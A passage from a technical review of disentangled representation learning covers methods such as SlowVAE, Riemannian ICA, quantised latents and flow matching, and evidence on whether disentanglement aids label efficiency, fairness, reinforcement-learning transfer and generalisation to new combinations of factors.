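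The rule nevertheless worked well in their experiments on the five standard image collections. Ada-GVAE consistently scored higher on disentanglement than the unsupervised VAEs, and was competitive even when they used labels to choose the best unsupervised models. They needed only the reconstruction error on pairs to choose among their own models. The ordinary KL weight, β = 1, usually worked best, so training on pairs had largely removed the need for beta-VAE's heavy penalty. Knowing exactly which factors had changed generally improved the scores further. But when several factors had changed and the older GVAE method was given only one of them, its scores fell.

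Locatello and colleagues made their pairs by redrawing independent factors in datasets that contain every combination of factor values, and they left tests on data with unobserved factors to later work. In real video, by contrast, a moving camera can slightly change almost everything in the picture.

### Sequences that change sparsely

SlowVAE, from *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), assumes that most factors barely change from one video frame to the next while a few change a lot. It gives the change in the latents, Δ, a Laplace distribution:

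$$p(\Delta)\propto e^{-\lambda\sum_i|\Delta_i|}$$

If a disc's size changes by one unit and nothing else changes, the absolute changes in the latents sum to 1. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, the same change moves two of them by 0.71 each, and the sum is 1.41. The larger sum makes typical sequences less probable under the rotated latents. A normal distribution would give both cases the same probability, because it depends on the sum of squares, which is 1 in each. Under its assumptions, SlowVAE recovers the factors up to their order and sign, which is a stronger guarantee than Ada-GVAE's.

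Some evidence suggests that natural video fits the assumption. Sharma (2025), in *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, describes factors that usually change by small amounts, with occasional large jumps. However, the SlowVAE evidence covers each factor's changes separately and does not establish that factors change independently of each other. They often don't. For example, a car's size and position in the image change together as it drives towards the camera. SlowVAE also did badly on Zietlow and colleagues' altered images, so a guarantee about the ideal model does not ensure that training will find the factors.

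Many modern image encoders learn from artificial pairs instead. Researchers crop or recolour a photograph, for example, and train the encoder to give both versions similar codes. Sharma found that such encoders keep what these alterations leave unchanged, such as the type of object, and tend to discard position, hue and rotation. In theory, this training can separate all the factors if the alterations change every one, but the alterations in common use change only some.

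### A few labels

Researchers can use labels for a small part of the dataset to choose among models trained without labels, or to guide training itself. In the experiments of *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), choosing among models worked with very few labels, even noisy ones, and using the labels in training worked better still. Both methods worked when labels were imprecise or covered only some of the factors. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels were needed for 0.01–0.5% of the data, across seven datasets. For dSprites, 0.01% is about 74 images.

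*An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) combines two common ways of using labels in training. A label loss penalises the difference between a latent and the factor's recorded value. Label replacement gives the decoder the recorded value in place of the latent. Both methods tie a particular latent to a particular factor, which unlabelled images cannot do.

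The support for semi-supervised methods is experimental, and Khemakhem and colleagues knew of no identifiability proof for them when they published iVAE. But the assumption behind these methods is the easiest to meet outside synthetic images, since people can often label a few hundred photographs for properties they care about. The drawback is that labels cannot reveal a factor nobody has thought of.

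### Restricting the decoder's geometry

Daniella Horan, Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss proved in 2021 that unlabelled data are enough to recover the factors if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian and the decoder is locally isometric. Under a locally isometric decoder, a small step of a given length in the latent space changes the image by the same amount wherever it starts and whichever direction it takes. This rules out the three-step mixture of uniform latents described earlier, because converting between uniform and normal values stretches some regions and compresses others. Only shifts, rotations and reflections are still possible, and linear ICA can resolve the rotations and reflections.

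Real images can easily violate this assumption. Even dSprites does, because the effect of moving a shape depends on its size.

A conformal decoder is less restricted, because it must preserve angles but can stretch some regions more than others. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, points out that this requirement is still very restrictive. If there are as many latents as observed variables, and more than two of each, the only conformal maps are Möbius transformations, which combine shifts, rotations, scalings and inversions.

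Cunningham's own method, Riemannian ICA, does without a single decoder for the whole dataset and looks for independent directions around one data point at a time. If the local coordinates s are independent, then log p(s) is a sum of separate terms, so its mixed second derivatives are zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2\log p(s)}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}=0\quad\text{for } i\neq j$$

The method computes the matrix of second derivatives, corrects it for the curvature of the space, and rotates the coordinates until the matrix is diagonal. The resulting coordinates are unique, apart from order and sign, only if the diagonal entries all differ. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the entries are all equal, so any rotation leaves the matrix diagonal. A diagonal matrix at one point is also necessary for independence but not sufficient.

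Riemannian ICA recovered the sources with a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1.00 in every test on simulated data from four geometric spaces, including a sphere and a flat torus, each with 32 or 36 dimensions. Depending on the space and the coordinates, linear ICA scored between 0.38 and 0.99, and a conformal version of nonlinear ICA between 0.35 and 0.90. But Riemannian ICA used the exact geometry and probability density that generated the data, so the tests confirm the mathematics only under ideal conditions. Cunningham did not compare it with beta-VAE or test it on images. Applying it to a typical pretrained image encoder would require third derivatives of the network, which take too much computation.

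### Latents with a few fixed values

QLAE, the quantised-latent autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues, restricts each latent to a small set of learned values and uses strong weight decay to keep the network's weights small. The decoder receives the same few values in many combinations. Hsu and colleagues expected a network with small weights to work best when each value has the same meaning whatever the other latents are. This favours separate factors but doesn't guarantee them. The earlier generator of red and blue squares and circles had two binary codes, and the version that mixed colour and shape was just as valid as the one that separated them.

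In 2024, Hsu and others combined quantised latents, a penalty on dependence between latents, and a modified Hessian penalty in a method called Tripod. They found that it needed all three parts for its best scores.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues use quantised vectors instead of single numbers. Their code for an image is a sum of pairs:

$$z=s_1\otimes v_1+\dots+s_m\otimes v_m$$

Each s_i is a fixed random vector that acts as a name, such as "colour", and each v_i is a vector that holds a value, such as "red". Training determines what each name stands for. The operation ⊗ is circular convolution, which combines two vectors into another of the same length. Applying an approximate inverse of s_i to z returns v_i plus noise from the other pairs. A small network reduces the noise, and the model replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors. This type of code is called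 a holographic reduced representation (HRR).

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, using the same encoder and decoder design and averaging over five runs. MPI3D-Complex contains real images of more complicated objects, while Falcor3D and Isaac3D are rendered scenes. Each cell lists DCI disentanglement, then InfoM, the modularity score from InfoMEC.

| Method | Shapes3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D-Complex |
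|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.64 | 0.28 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.37 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| QLAE | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.56 |
| HRR | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.51 |

HRR beat beta-VAE on both measures on every dataset except Falcor3D, where beta-VAE was ahead by 0.01 on InfoM. Much of the advantage in DCI probably comes simply from using discrete values. VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that uses quantised vectors but was not designed for disentanglement, averaged 0.62 on DCI across the four datasets, compared with 0.31 for beta-VAE, 0.59 for QLAE and 0.67 for HRR.

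Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also proved that the retrieved values are nearly independent when the vectors are long. But the proof holds the image fixed and concerns the noise in retrieval, so it doesn't show that different factors end up in different pairs. The paper leaves a connection to identifiability for later work.

Discrete latents suit factors such as shape, but lighting, distance and many other properties of real scenes vary continuously, so a quantised code can only approximate them.

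### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. They have no built-in compact code, so researchers who want to disentangle factors add an encoder that turns the image into a set of vectors, called tokens, which guide the generation. One such method, EncDiff, uses cross-attention, which lets each part of the image use mainly the tokens most relevant to it.

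Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, applied the same idea to flow matching. A pretrained encoder first compresses the image to z₁. The model draws random noise z₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, then learns to predict the velocity from one to the other:

$$z_t=(1-t)z_0+tz_1,\qquad \text{velocity}=z_1-z_0$$

To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity. Twenty tokens guide the prediction. At each location, it divides the velocity among the tokens in shares that add up to one, and a penalty discourages overlap between any two tokens' contributions.

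Because every contribution is a positive share of the same velocity, two contributions overlap unless they act in different places. The penalty therefore favours factors that occupy separate areas, such as floor colour and wall colour, but does not obviously encourage separating an object's colour from its shape. The masks of Zhu and colleagues rely on a similar assumption that factors occupy separate areas. The assumption should be about as plausible here for photographs, holding well for a hat or a background but poorly for lighting.

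Chi and colleagues give no scores for beta-VAE. The closest method in their comparison is beta-TCVAE. The table shows DCI disentanglement scores. The last column is for MPI3D-toy, a simulated version of MPI3D, so it is not comparable with the MPI3D-Complex scores above.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.140 | 0.613 | 0.237 |
| EncDiff (diffusion) | 0.279 | 0.969 | 0.685 |
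| DyGA (diffusion) | 0.414 | 0.938 | 0.627 |
| Flow matching | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 |

The newer models score far higher than the VAE, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the training objective. The flow-matching model also has a pretrained encoder and a different network, and the beta-TCVAE scores match those that Ren and colleagues published years earlier. Chi and colleagues' tests suggest that cross-attention matters most. Replacing it with another way of supplying the tokens reduced the MPI3D-toy score from 0.710 to 0.440, while removing the overlap penalty reduced it only to 0.637.

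They also tested the model on the CelebA photographs, using a score that measures, for each labelled attribute, how much better the best latent detects it than the second best. Flow matching scored 0.913, DyGA 0.905 and FactorVAE 0.137. The difference between the first two is smaller than the variation between runs. As with MIG, the score can be high even if one latent detects several attributes.

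### Experiments on physical systems

In a laboratory, the choice of experiment can serve as side information. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues consider objects with a mass m and a charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force, which depends only on m, and another measures the force in an electric field, which depends only on q. A model that encodes (m, q) needs only one latent to predict each force, whereas a model that encodes (m, m + q) needs both latents to predict the electric force. Requiring the model to use as few latents as possible for each experiment therefore rules out the second code.

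They call a code that meets this requirement a minimal action-induced representation, and prove that it separates the latents shared by several experiments from the rest. The result depends on which experiments are available. If the electric force is only measured together with gravity, a code of (m, m + q) is as good as (m, q), where m is mass and q is charge, so only the mass is guaranteed its own latent.

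One VAE has two encoders. The first takes the observations and sets the means of the latents. The second takes the choice of experiment and sets how much noise each latent receives, so latents that the experiment does not need become pure noise. In a simulation with collision and electric-field experiments, one latent encoded the mass and the other encoded the charge-to-mass ratio q/m, which determines how a charged object accelerates in the electric field. When an uncontrolled magnetic field affected both experiments, the latents mixed mass and charge.

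The comparison with beta-VAE used data generated by random functions of four factors, not images. Over 20 runs, the new model almost completely separated the one factor that both experiments shared. It had a clearly higher MIG for that factor than several beta-VAE variants, including some that also received the choice of experiment as input. Its MIG for the other three factors, which the theorem does not cover, was much lower.

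*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a physical parameter usually affects only part of a system. Suppose one parameter affects only the first of two moving objects and another affects only the second. If a model instead learns their average and half their difference, both objects depend on both learned parameters, which makes four links instead of two. Training the model to use as few links as possible therefore favours the separate parameters. This method can identify a parameter as long as no other parameter affects everything that parameter affects. If the links change over time, as when a ball's mass matters only during a collision, the two parameters need to differ in this way only at some point.

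In four simulated systems, the version that allowed links to change over time consistently reached a high MCC. A VAE with an ordinary decoder predicted the motion about as well but mixed the parameters. The method requires the number of parameters to be known beforehand. Scientists can often check whether the assumptions of both approaches hold for a controlled experiment, but a collection of photographs rarely comes with a record of what someone did to the scene.

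### Realistic data in 2025

In *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) review a workshop on moving disentanglement beyond synthetic data, held at that year's ICCV computer vision conference. They write that the field "has largely remained confined to synthetic datasets" and blame the complexity of real data, the lack of good benchmarks and agreed measures, and the weaker inductive biases available in realistic settings.

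The nine accepted papers mostly add information from outside the images. One uses text descriptions to guide the latents of a diffusion model, and reports better separation on realistic images than earlier VAE and diffusion methods. Another generates driving scenes with separate codes for scene content, weather and speed, but derives them from labels. Two papers on video separate what stays fixed from what moves, which is a coarser division than one latent per factor. Others, such as one that compresses images by having GPT-4o redraw them from a written description, have little to do with recovering factors.

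## Do disentangled representations save labels and transfer better?

Disentangled representations sometimes save labels and transfer better, but the benefit depends on the task and the learner. It is clearest when the task requires comparing factors or the learner uses one latent at a time. It is small or absent when the learner is a neural network with plenty of training data, or when the encoder receives images unlike those it was trained on.

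### When separate latents should help

Suppose the task is to tell whether a shape is in the right half of a picture. If the code stores the horizontal and vertical positions x and y in separate latents, the learner needs only a threshold on x. It should find that threshold from few labelled examples, and later changes in the shape's colour or height should not affect its answers.

If the code stores u = x + y and v = x − y instead, a single threshold is not enough. When positions are spread evenly over the picture and measured from its centre, a decision tree with one threshold on u is right 75% of the time. Adding two thresholds on v can raise this to about 92%, but the tree needs more examples to place each extra threshold.

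A linear classifier doesn't have this problem, because u + v = 2x. Rotating the latents makes no difference to a linear classifier with the usual penalty on squared weights, because rotating the weights in the same way gives the same predictions and the same penalty. Neural networks can also undo nonlinear mixing if they have enough data. The argument therefore applies only to learners for which mixing is hard to undo. It also fails if the encoder has discarded a factor that the task needs, however well it separates the others.

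### Predicting factors from 100 labels

Locatello and colleagues tested the argument on the VAEs from their study of more than 14,000 models. They trained logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, and gradient-boosted trees to predict each factor from the latents, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images. They then computed a ratio for each model:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{average accuracy with 100 labels}}{\text{average accuracy with 10,000 labels}}$$

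If disentanglement saves labels, models with higher disentanglement scores should lose less accuracy when labels are scarce, so the ratio of their accuracy with few labels to their accuracy with many should be closer to 1. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable relationship across all the datasets. The main exception was boosted trees on Shapes3D, and to some extent on Cars3D, where models with higher MIG and DCI disentanglement had higher ratios. Boosted trees would be expected to benefit, since each split uses a single latent. Logistic regression could not have shown any benefit from undoing a pure rotation.

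The ratio can be higher for a worse code. A code with an accuracy of 45% with fewer labels and 50% with more gets 0.90, while a code with 72% and 90% gets 0.80, although it is more accurate in both cases. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on the dSprites variant with backgrounds from *The Scream* because their accuracy was low even with 10,000 labels.

Locatello and colleagues also warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so better models might give a different result. They expected larger benefits on tasks that depend more directly on how the code is organised.

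### Better organised, or just more informative?

In the same experiments, models with higher disentanglement scores usually predicted the factors more accurately on dSprites and its variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D. The relationship was weak or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. Even a strong relationship does not prove that separating the factors helped, because a disentangled code may also hold more information. If one encoder records an object's rotation and another discards it, the first will allow better predictions of rotation however it arranges its latents. Some disentanglement scores, including DCI and SAP, also come from predictors trained on the code, so they may partly measure how much information it holds.

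One way to control for the amount of information in a representation is to compare models that allow equally accurate predictions of the factors. For each model, researchers find the five others with the closest accuracy and subtract their average result from the model's own. For instance, a model with an error of 0.10, whose five neighbours average 0.13, gets an adjusted error of −0.03. If more disentangled models still do better after this adjustment, the amount of information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

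The adjustment can also remove part of a real benefit. Boosted trees may predict factors more accurately from a disentangled code because its factors are separate, even if a mixed code holds the same information. So if a relationship disappears after the adjustment, how the code is organised may still matter, though a relationship that remains is good evidence that it does.

### Abstract visual reasoning

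The best evidence that disentangled representations save labels comes from puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are common in intelligence tests. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019), each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One to three factors, such as wall colour and object shape, stay the same within each row. The solver has to identify these factors from the two complete rows, then choose which of six pictures completes the third.

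Separate latents should help here because solving the puzzle means checking whether particular factors match. If wall colour has its own latent, three pictures with the same wall colour have the same value for that latent. If each latent mixes several factors, all the latents may differ between those pictures, and the solver has to undo the mixing before it can compare the factors.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 VAEs on individual pictures from Shapes3D and a modified dSprites, using the same six methods as the Locatello study. For each VAE, they trained ten networks, 3,600 in total, to solve puzzles from its latents. To score a candidate answer, each network processes every pair of pictures in the puzzle's grid, including the candidate, and combines the results.

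Early in training, the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles. DCI disentanglement correlated slightly less strongly, and MIG and SAP only weakly. The information explanation does not fit these results well, because most of the VAEs reconstructed the pictures accurately, and reconstruction error at this stage predicted puzzle accuracy much less well than disentanglement did.

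By the end of training, the strong correlation with disentanglement had disappeared, and reconstruction error was the better predictor of accuracy. Average accuracy was then about 80% on dSprites and 90% on Shapes3D. With enough examples, the networks could apparently use mixed codes as long as the codes contained the necessary information.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues describe the first 20,000 training steps as the few-sample regime, but each step used 32 new puzzles, so those steps used 640,000 labelled puzzles. The full 100,000 steps used 3.2 million. The experiment shows that disentanglement can speed up learning on a hard task, but not that it makes a hundred labels enough.

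Some of the advantage came from pretraining of any kind. Networks that learned directly from pixels did poorly on average even after 3.2 million puzzles, because some runs never did better than guessing. Networks with a randomly chosen VAE did better, and those given the true factors did well after only a few steps.

Locatello and colleagues later repeated the Shapes3D test with Ada-GVAE. Models with lower reconstruction error on pairs of images, a sign of better disentanglement, led to much higher puzzle accuracy when there were few examples, but the benefit again disappeared when there were more.

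### Fairness to an attribute nobody recorded

A classifier may need to make predictions that don't depend on a sensitive attribute, such as gender, even when that attribute is missing from its training data. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether disentanglement helps in this case. Their fairness criterion was demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the sensitive attribute.

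Predictions can violate demographic parity even when the target and the sensitive attribute are independent. The grey patch in the earlier example could be a pale surface in dim light or a dark one in bright light. A dark surface in dim light looks black, and a pale one in bright light looks white. If all four combinations are equally likely, a perfectly calibrated classifier predicts "pale" for no black patches, half of the grey ones and all of the white ones. It therefore predicts "pale" 25% of the time in dim light and 75% in bright light, although the lighting has no effect on the surface.

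No representation could achieve both accuracy and parity in that example, because the picture does not contain enough information. More often, the picture determines both factors, but the classifier fails to separate them completely. If the target and the sensitive attribute have separate latents, the classifier can learn to ignore the sensitive attribute's latent, since it does not help to predict the target.

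Locatello and colleagues measured unfairness as the average difference between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for each value of the sensitive factor:

$$\text{unfairness}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}TV\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\,|\,s)\big)$$

Here TV is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the lighting example, the classifier predicts "pale" 50% of the time overall, so unfairness is 0.25.

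"On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations" took 12,600 VAEs trained on seven datasets and used every pair of factors in turn as the target and the sensitive attribute. It trained boosted trees to predict each target from 10,000 labelled images. Unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets. It was consistently lower for VAEs with higher disentanglement scores on every metric except Modularity, and the relationship was strongest for DCI disentanglement.

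The relationship weakened after adjustment for accuracy but remained on most datasets. The main exceptions were the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and MIG, DCI and SAP on SmallNORB. This is reasonable evidence that separation itself reduces unfairness, though the study used only boosted trees, the kind of learner most likely to benefit from separation.

Choosing the most accurate classifier for a given target also gave a fairer one than choosing at random 84.2% of the time, without requiring knowledge of the sensitive attribute. This works only if someone has trained many representations of varying quality to choose from.

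All the factors in these experiments were independent, but in real decisions a sensitive attribute is often correlated with the target. Ignoring the attribute's latent would then not be enough for demographic parity, because accurate predictions of the target would still differ between groups.

### DARLA: learning to see before learning to act

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a disentangled representation helps a policy keep working when the agent's surroundings change.

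They illustrate the idea with an agent that should collect oranges and avoid apples. During training, oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones. An agent whose latents mix fruit and room may learn that "orange in a blue room" is good, and then fail when the rooms are swapped. An agent with separate latents for each can learn to ignore the room.

DARLA works in three stages:

1. A beta-VAE learns from unlabelled images of the environment.
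2. Its encoder is frozen, and the agent learns a policy from the latents.
3. The agent uses that policy in a changed environment, without further training.

One test used DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game in which the agent gained a point for each can or balloon and lost one for each hat or cake. While learning the policy, the agent encountered cans and hats only in a green room, and it was then tested on them in a pink room. The encoder had already received images of every object in both rooms, so the combination was new only to the policy. In the other tests, a robot arm learned in simulation to reach for an object, then had to do so with new camera angles and object colours, or in the real world.

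Higgins and colleagues compared DARLA with standard agents and with versions of DARLA that used an entangled beta-VAE or another type of autoencoder. DARLA usually performed best in the changed environments. The paper reports its median improvement over the standard agents as 270.3% in one place and 2.7 times in another. These figures differ, but either would be a large improvement. In DeepMind Lab, performance after the change also correlated with a measure of disentanglement (r = 0.6).

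In the robot-arm experiments, DARLA's encoder used only 8 of its 32 latents while the mixed encoder used all of them, so extra information cannot explain DARLA's advantage over the mixed version. But the two encoders differed in more than disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues trained DARLA's encoder with β = 175 and the mixed one with β = 1, and a heavier KL penalty also makes an encoder discard detail. Discarding detail could itself help if the detail changes between environments. The measure behind the 0.6 correlation was also rough, based on how well a linear classifier could identify the room and object from the latents.

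Letting the encoder keep learning alongside the policy gave mixed results. With the learning algorithm A3C, the agent did much worse in the new environments, as one would expect if the encoder had adapted too closely to the old environment. With another algorithm, DQN, the agent did very well, and Higgins and colleagues could not explain why.

### From simulated to real images

Simulations are attractive for training because a program can generate unlimited images and record every factor. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) introduced the MPI3D dataset in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* to test whether what VAEs learn from simulated images carries over to real ones. The dataset includes photographs of the real robot arm and two simulated copies, one simple and one almost indistinguishable from the photographs.

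They trained 90 VAEs on each of the three versions. The encoders learned from simulation did not transfer well to the photographs: VAEs trained on either simulation, even the realistic one, had much lower MIG scores there than VAEs trained on the photographs.

Choices of method and penalty strength transferred better. Gondal and colleagues picked the combination that did best in simulation, used it to train a model on photographs, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. Combinations picked using the realistic simulation beat the random model 72% of the time, and those picked using the simple simulation did so 78% of the time. With only three random seeds per setting, that difference may be due to chance. Locatello and colleagues had found much less benefit when they carried settings over to unrelated datasets. Someone who can simulate the scene of interest may therefore be able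 to tune a VAE without labelling real images, though the VAE would still have to train on them.

### A robot finger and a cube

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues examined transfer in more detail in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020). Their images show a robot finger with three joints and a cube in a shallow bowl. The seven factors are the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The dataset has a million simulated images and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot. The simulated images cover less than 0.1% of the 1.52 billion possible combinations of these factors.

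These images are harder than the standard ones. The finger can hide part of the cube, and it cannot pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations of factors are impossible. The small networks from earlier studies failed to capture all the factors, so Dittadi and colleagues designed a much deeper one. The cube's rotation and the lowest joint were the hardest to encode because they change few pixels.

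They trained 1,080 VAEs, varying the weight β, the number of latents, the training schedule and the random seed. They trained half of the models on single images and the other half, using a version of Ada-GVAE, on pairs of images that differed in one factor. They added noise to the input images for half of each group.

Only the models trained on pairs separated the factors well, and 29% of them scored above 0.99 on DCI disentanglement. The best models even separated factors that could not vary freely in the training data, so the finger moved through the cube in their latent traversals.

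Dittadi and colleagues trained boosted trees and small neural networks to predict the factors from the latents, then tested how well they transferred to changed conditions. They averaged the errors over all factors except cube colour. The last column of the table shows how strongly disentanglement was associated with lower error for boosted trees.

| Predictor's training images | Test images | In the encoder's training set? | Link with disentanglement |
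|---|---|---|---|
| One cube colour | Seven other colours | Yes | Strong |
| Four colours from one end of the colour range | Four colours from the other end | Yes | Strong |
| Every other colour | The four colours in between | Yes | Strong |
| All eight colours | Four new colours | No | Weaker |
| All eight colours, simulated | Photographs of the real robot | No | Slight at best |

When the encoder had already trained on the test colours, more disentangled models gave clearly better predictions. This is expected, because a change of colour in a disentangled code moves only the latent for colour, which a predictor of position can ignore. The relationship was only mild for neural networks, which seemed to benefit mainly when disentanglement was very high. Dittadi and colleagues attribute this difference to the ability of neural networks to separate factors that are mixed in the code, given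 enough data and capacity.

When the images were new to the encoder as well, disentanglement made little difference. Disentanglement scores measure how an encoder represents familiar images, so a high score does not guarantee that it will represent unfamiliar ones correctly. An encoder that separates colour from position perfectly for red and blue cubes may still encode the wrong position for a yellow cube if it has never processed one.

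Adding noise to the input during training helped much more in this case. Encoders trained with noise located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% on each axis. The noise made no difference when the encoder had already trained on similar images.

### From predicting factors to controlling the robot

A year later, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, used the same robot for a much larger version of the DARLA experiment. They trained 240 encoders, half with beta-VAE and half with Ada-GVAE, and 11,520 policies. Most policies had to move the finger to the cube, and the rest had to push the cube to a target. The researchers trained the policies with four cube colours, then tested them with four colours that had appeared only in the encoder's training, with colours new to both encoder and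 policy, with a sphere in place of the cube, and on the real robot.

On the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success on colours in the encoder's training data, and none correlated with success on new colours. The weak correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared encoders whose outputs let a small neural network predict the factors equally well. Disentanglement therefore seemed to matter only because the more disentangled encoders were also more informative about the factors. The results for the pushing task were similar.

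They considered whether this was because neural-network policies have no tendency to use individual latents. To test this, they repeated all the experiments with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in the policy's first layer, which encourages a network to rely on fewer inputs. The penalty improved performance in changed conditions, but disentanglement still had no clear benefit.

These results weaken DARLA's case for disentanglement. DARLA compared far fewer encoders, and their different β values changed other properties too. The results do not rule out that disentanglement helps when experience is limited, because each reaching policy trained for about 2,400 attempts and nearly all became almost perfect at the original task. The policies also received the joint angles directly, so the encoder mainly had to supply the cube's position.

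Many policies transferred well anyway. Every policy brought the finger, on average, within 5 cm of a sphere in one of the colours used for policy training. On the real robot, about 80% of 50 selected policies got that close to green and blue cubes, without any training on real images.

Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to predict the factors from an encoder's latents, then measured its error under the same kind of change that the policy would face. This error was the best predictor of the policy's success, and was more useful for choosing an encoder than any disentanglement score. The test takes only a few labelled images and about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy.

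### Comparison with large pretrained encoders

These studies mostly compare autoencoders with one another, but someone building a robot or classifier today could instead use a large encoder pretrained on varied photographs or video. Träuble and colleagues expected other kinds of encoder to show similar trends, but tested only VAEs.

Pretraining on varied images does not guarantee good transfer either. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested pretrained encoders with agents that learn to predict the results of their actions. When conditions changed after training, only one encoder, VC-1, did well on both groups of tasks. On one group, a set of simulated control problems, the pretrained encoders did worse than encoders trained from scratch together with the agent.

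One possible reason is that, as Sharma found, encoders trained to ignore cropping and recolouring tend to discard position and hue, which a robot may need. A disentangled code that keeps every factor would avoid this problem. But the 2024 comparison also included autoencoders trained on images from the tasks themselves, which also did worse than encoders trained from scratch. The comparison did not test disentanglement, so a well-separated code might still have closed the gap. Its results do show that a disentangled encoder that beats other autoencoders, as DARLA did, is not necessarily the best choice for a new task.

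## Do disentangled models handle new combinations of familiar factors?

Disentangled models handle new combinations of familiar factors in easy cases, but not in general. They succeed when training leaves out only a small block of similar images, or when the factors affect separate parts of the picture, as the colours of a floor and a wall do. They usually fail when a whole range of combinations is missing and the factors affect the same pixels, as an object's shape and position do. Better disentanglement does not solve this, and decoders can fail even when they are given the exact factor values.

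Higgins and colleagues expected separate latents to let a model handle new combinations of familiar factors. A model trained only on images of blue squares and red circles, for example, should still handle a red square, as a person would. DARLA did not fully test this, because its encoder had already trained on the combinations that were new to the policy. A full test has to withhold those combinations from the encoder and decoder as well.

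### Three kinds of gap in the training data

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs on incomplete versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, then asked them to reconstruct the missing images. They left three kinds of gap, shown here with dSprites:

- *One combination missing.* They split each factor's values into three ranges, which gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks of images, and removed one block. It contained ellipses near the bottom right corner, within one range of sizes and one range of rotations.
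- *A range of combinations missing.* They removed every square from the right half of the picture, whatever its size, rotation or height. That is a sixth of the dataset. The models still trained on squares in the left half and on ellipses and hearts in the right half.
- *Values beyond the training range.* They removed every shape from the right half, so the positions themselves were new.

Leaving out a range of combinations is the best test of whether disentangled models handle new combinations of familiar factors. When only a single block is missing, the training set contains very similar images on every side of it, so a model could fill the gap without separating the factors. Positions beyond the training range are new values rather than new combinations of familiar ones, and Montero and colleagues acknowledge that separating the factors may not be enough to handle them.

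Montero and colleagues tested a plain VAE, beta-VAE with two penalty weights and FactorVAE with three, keeping the most disentangled of three runs for each. Every model could reconstruct images from the single missing block, but none could reconstruct images from the other two gaps. When the input was a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew a different shape that had appeared there in training. The degree of disentanglement, measured with a DCI score, made no difference to whether a model succeeded.

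None of these VAEs was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. Its average error on the missing images was lower, but it still could not draw squares on the right.

Training on reconstruction alone might do little to make a model learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore designed a composition task, in which the model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", meaning that it should redraw the first image with the shape of the second. Training on this task produced well-separated latents, even with β = 1, but the pattern of failures was the same. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

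| Missing from training | Disentanglement | Error, training images | Error, missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Values beyond the range | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Montero and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by similarity to training images instead of by recombining factors. They suggest that earlier successes may have had the same explanation. For example, a model from Higgins and others drew a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor without training on that combination, but it was unclear which similar rooms the training images included.

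### Encoder failures and interacting factors

A reconstruction can fail because the encoder gives the new image the wrong code, or because the decoder cannot reconstruct the image from the right one. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined the codes directly. They used the composition task to get highly disentangled models, and removed squares on the right from dSprites, pill shapes in half of the colours from Shapes3D, and cylinders at half of the arm's vertical positions from MPI3D.

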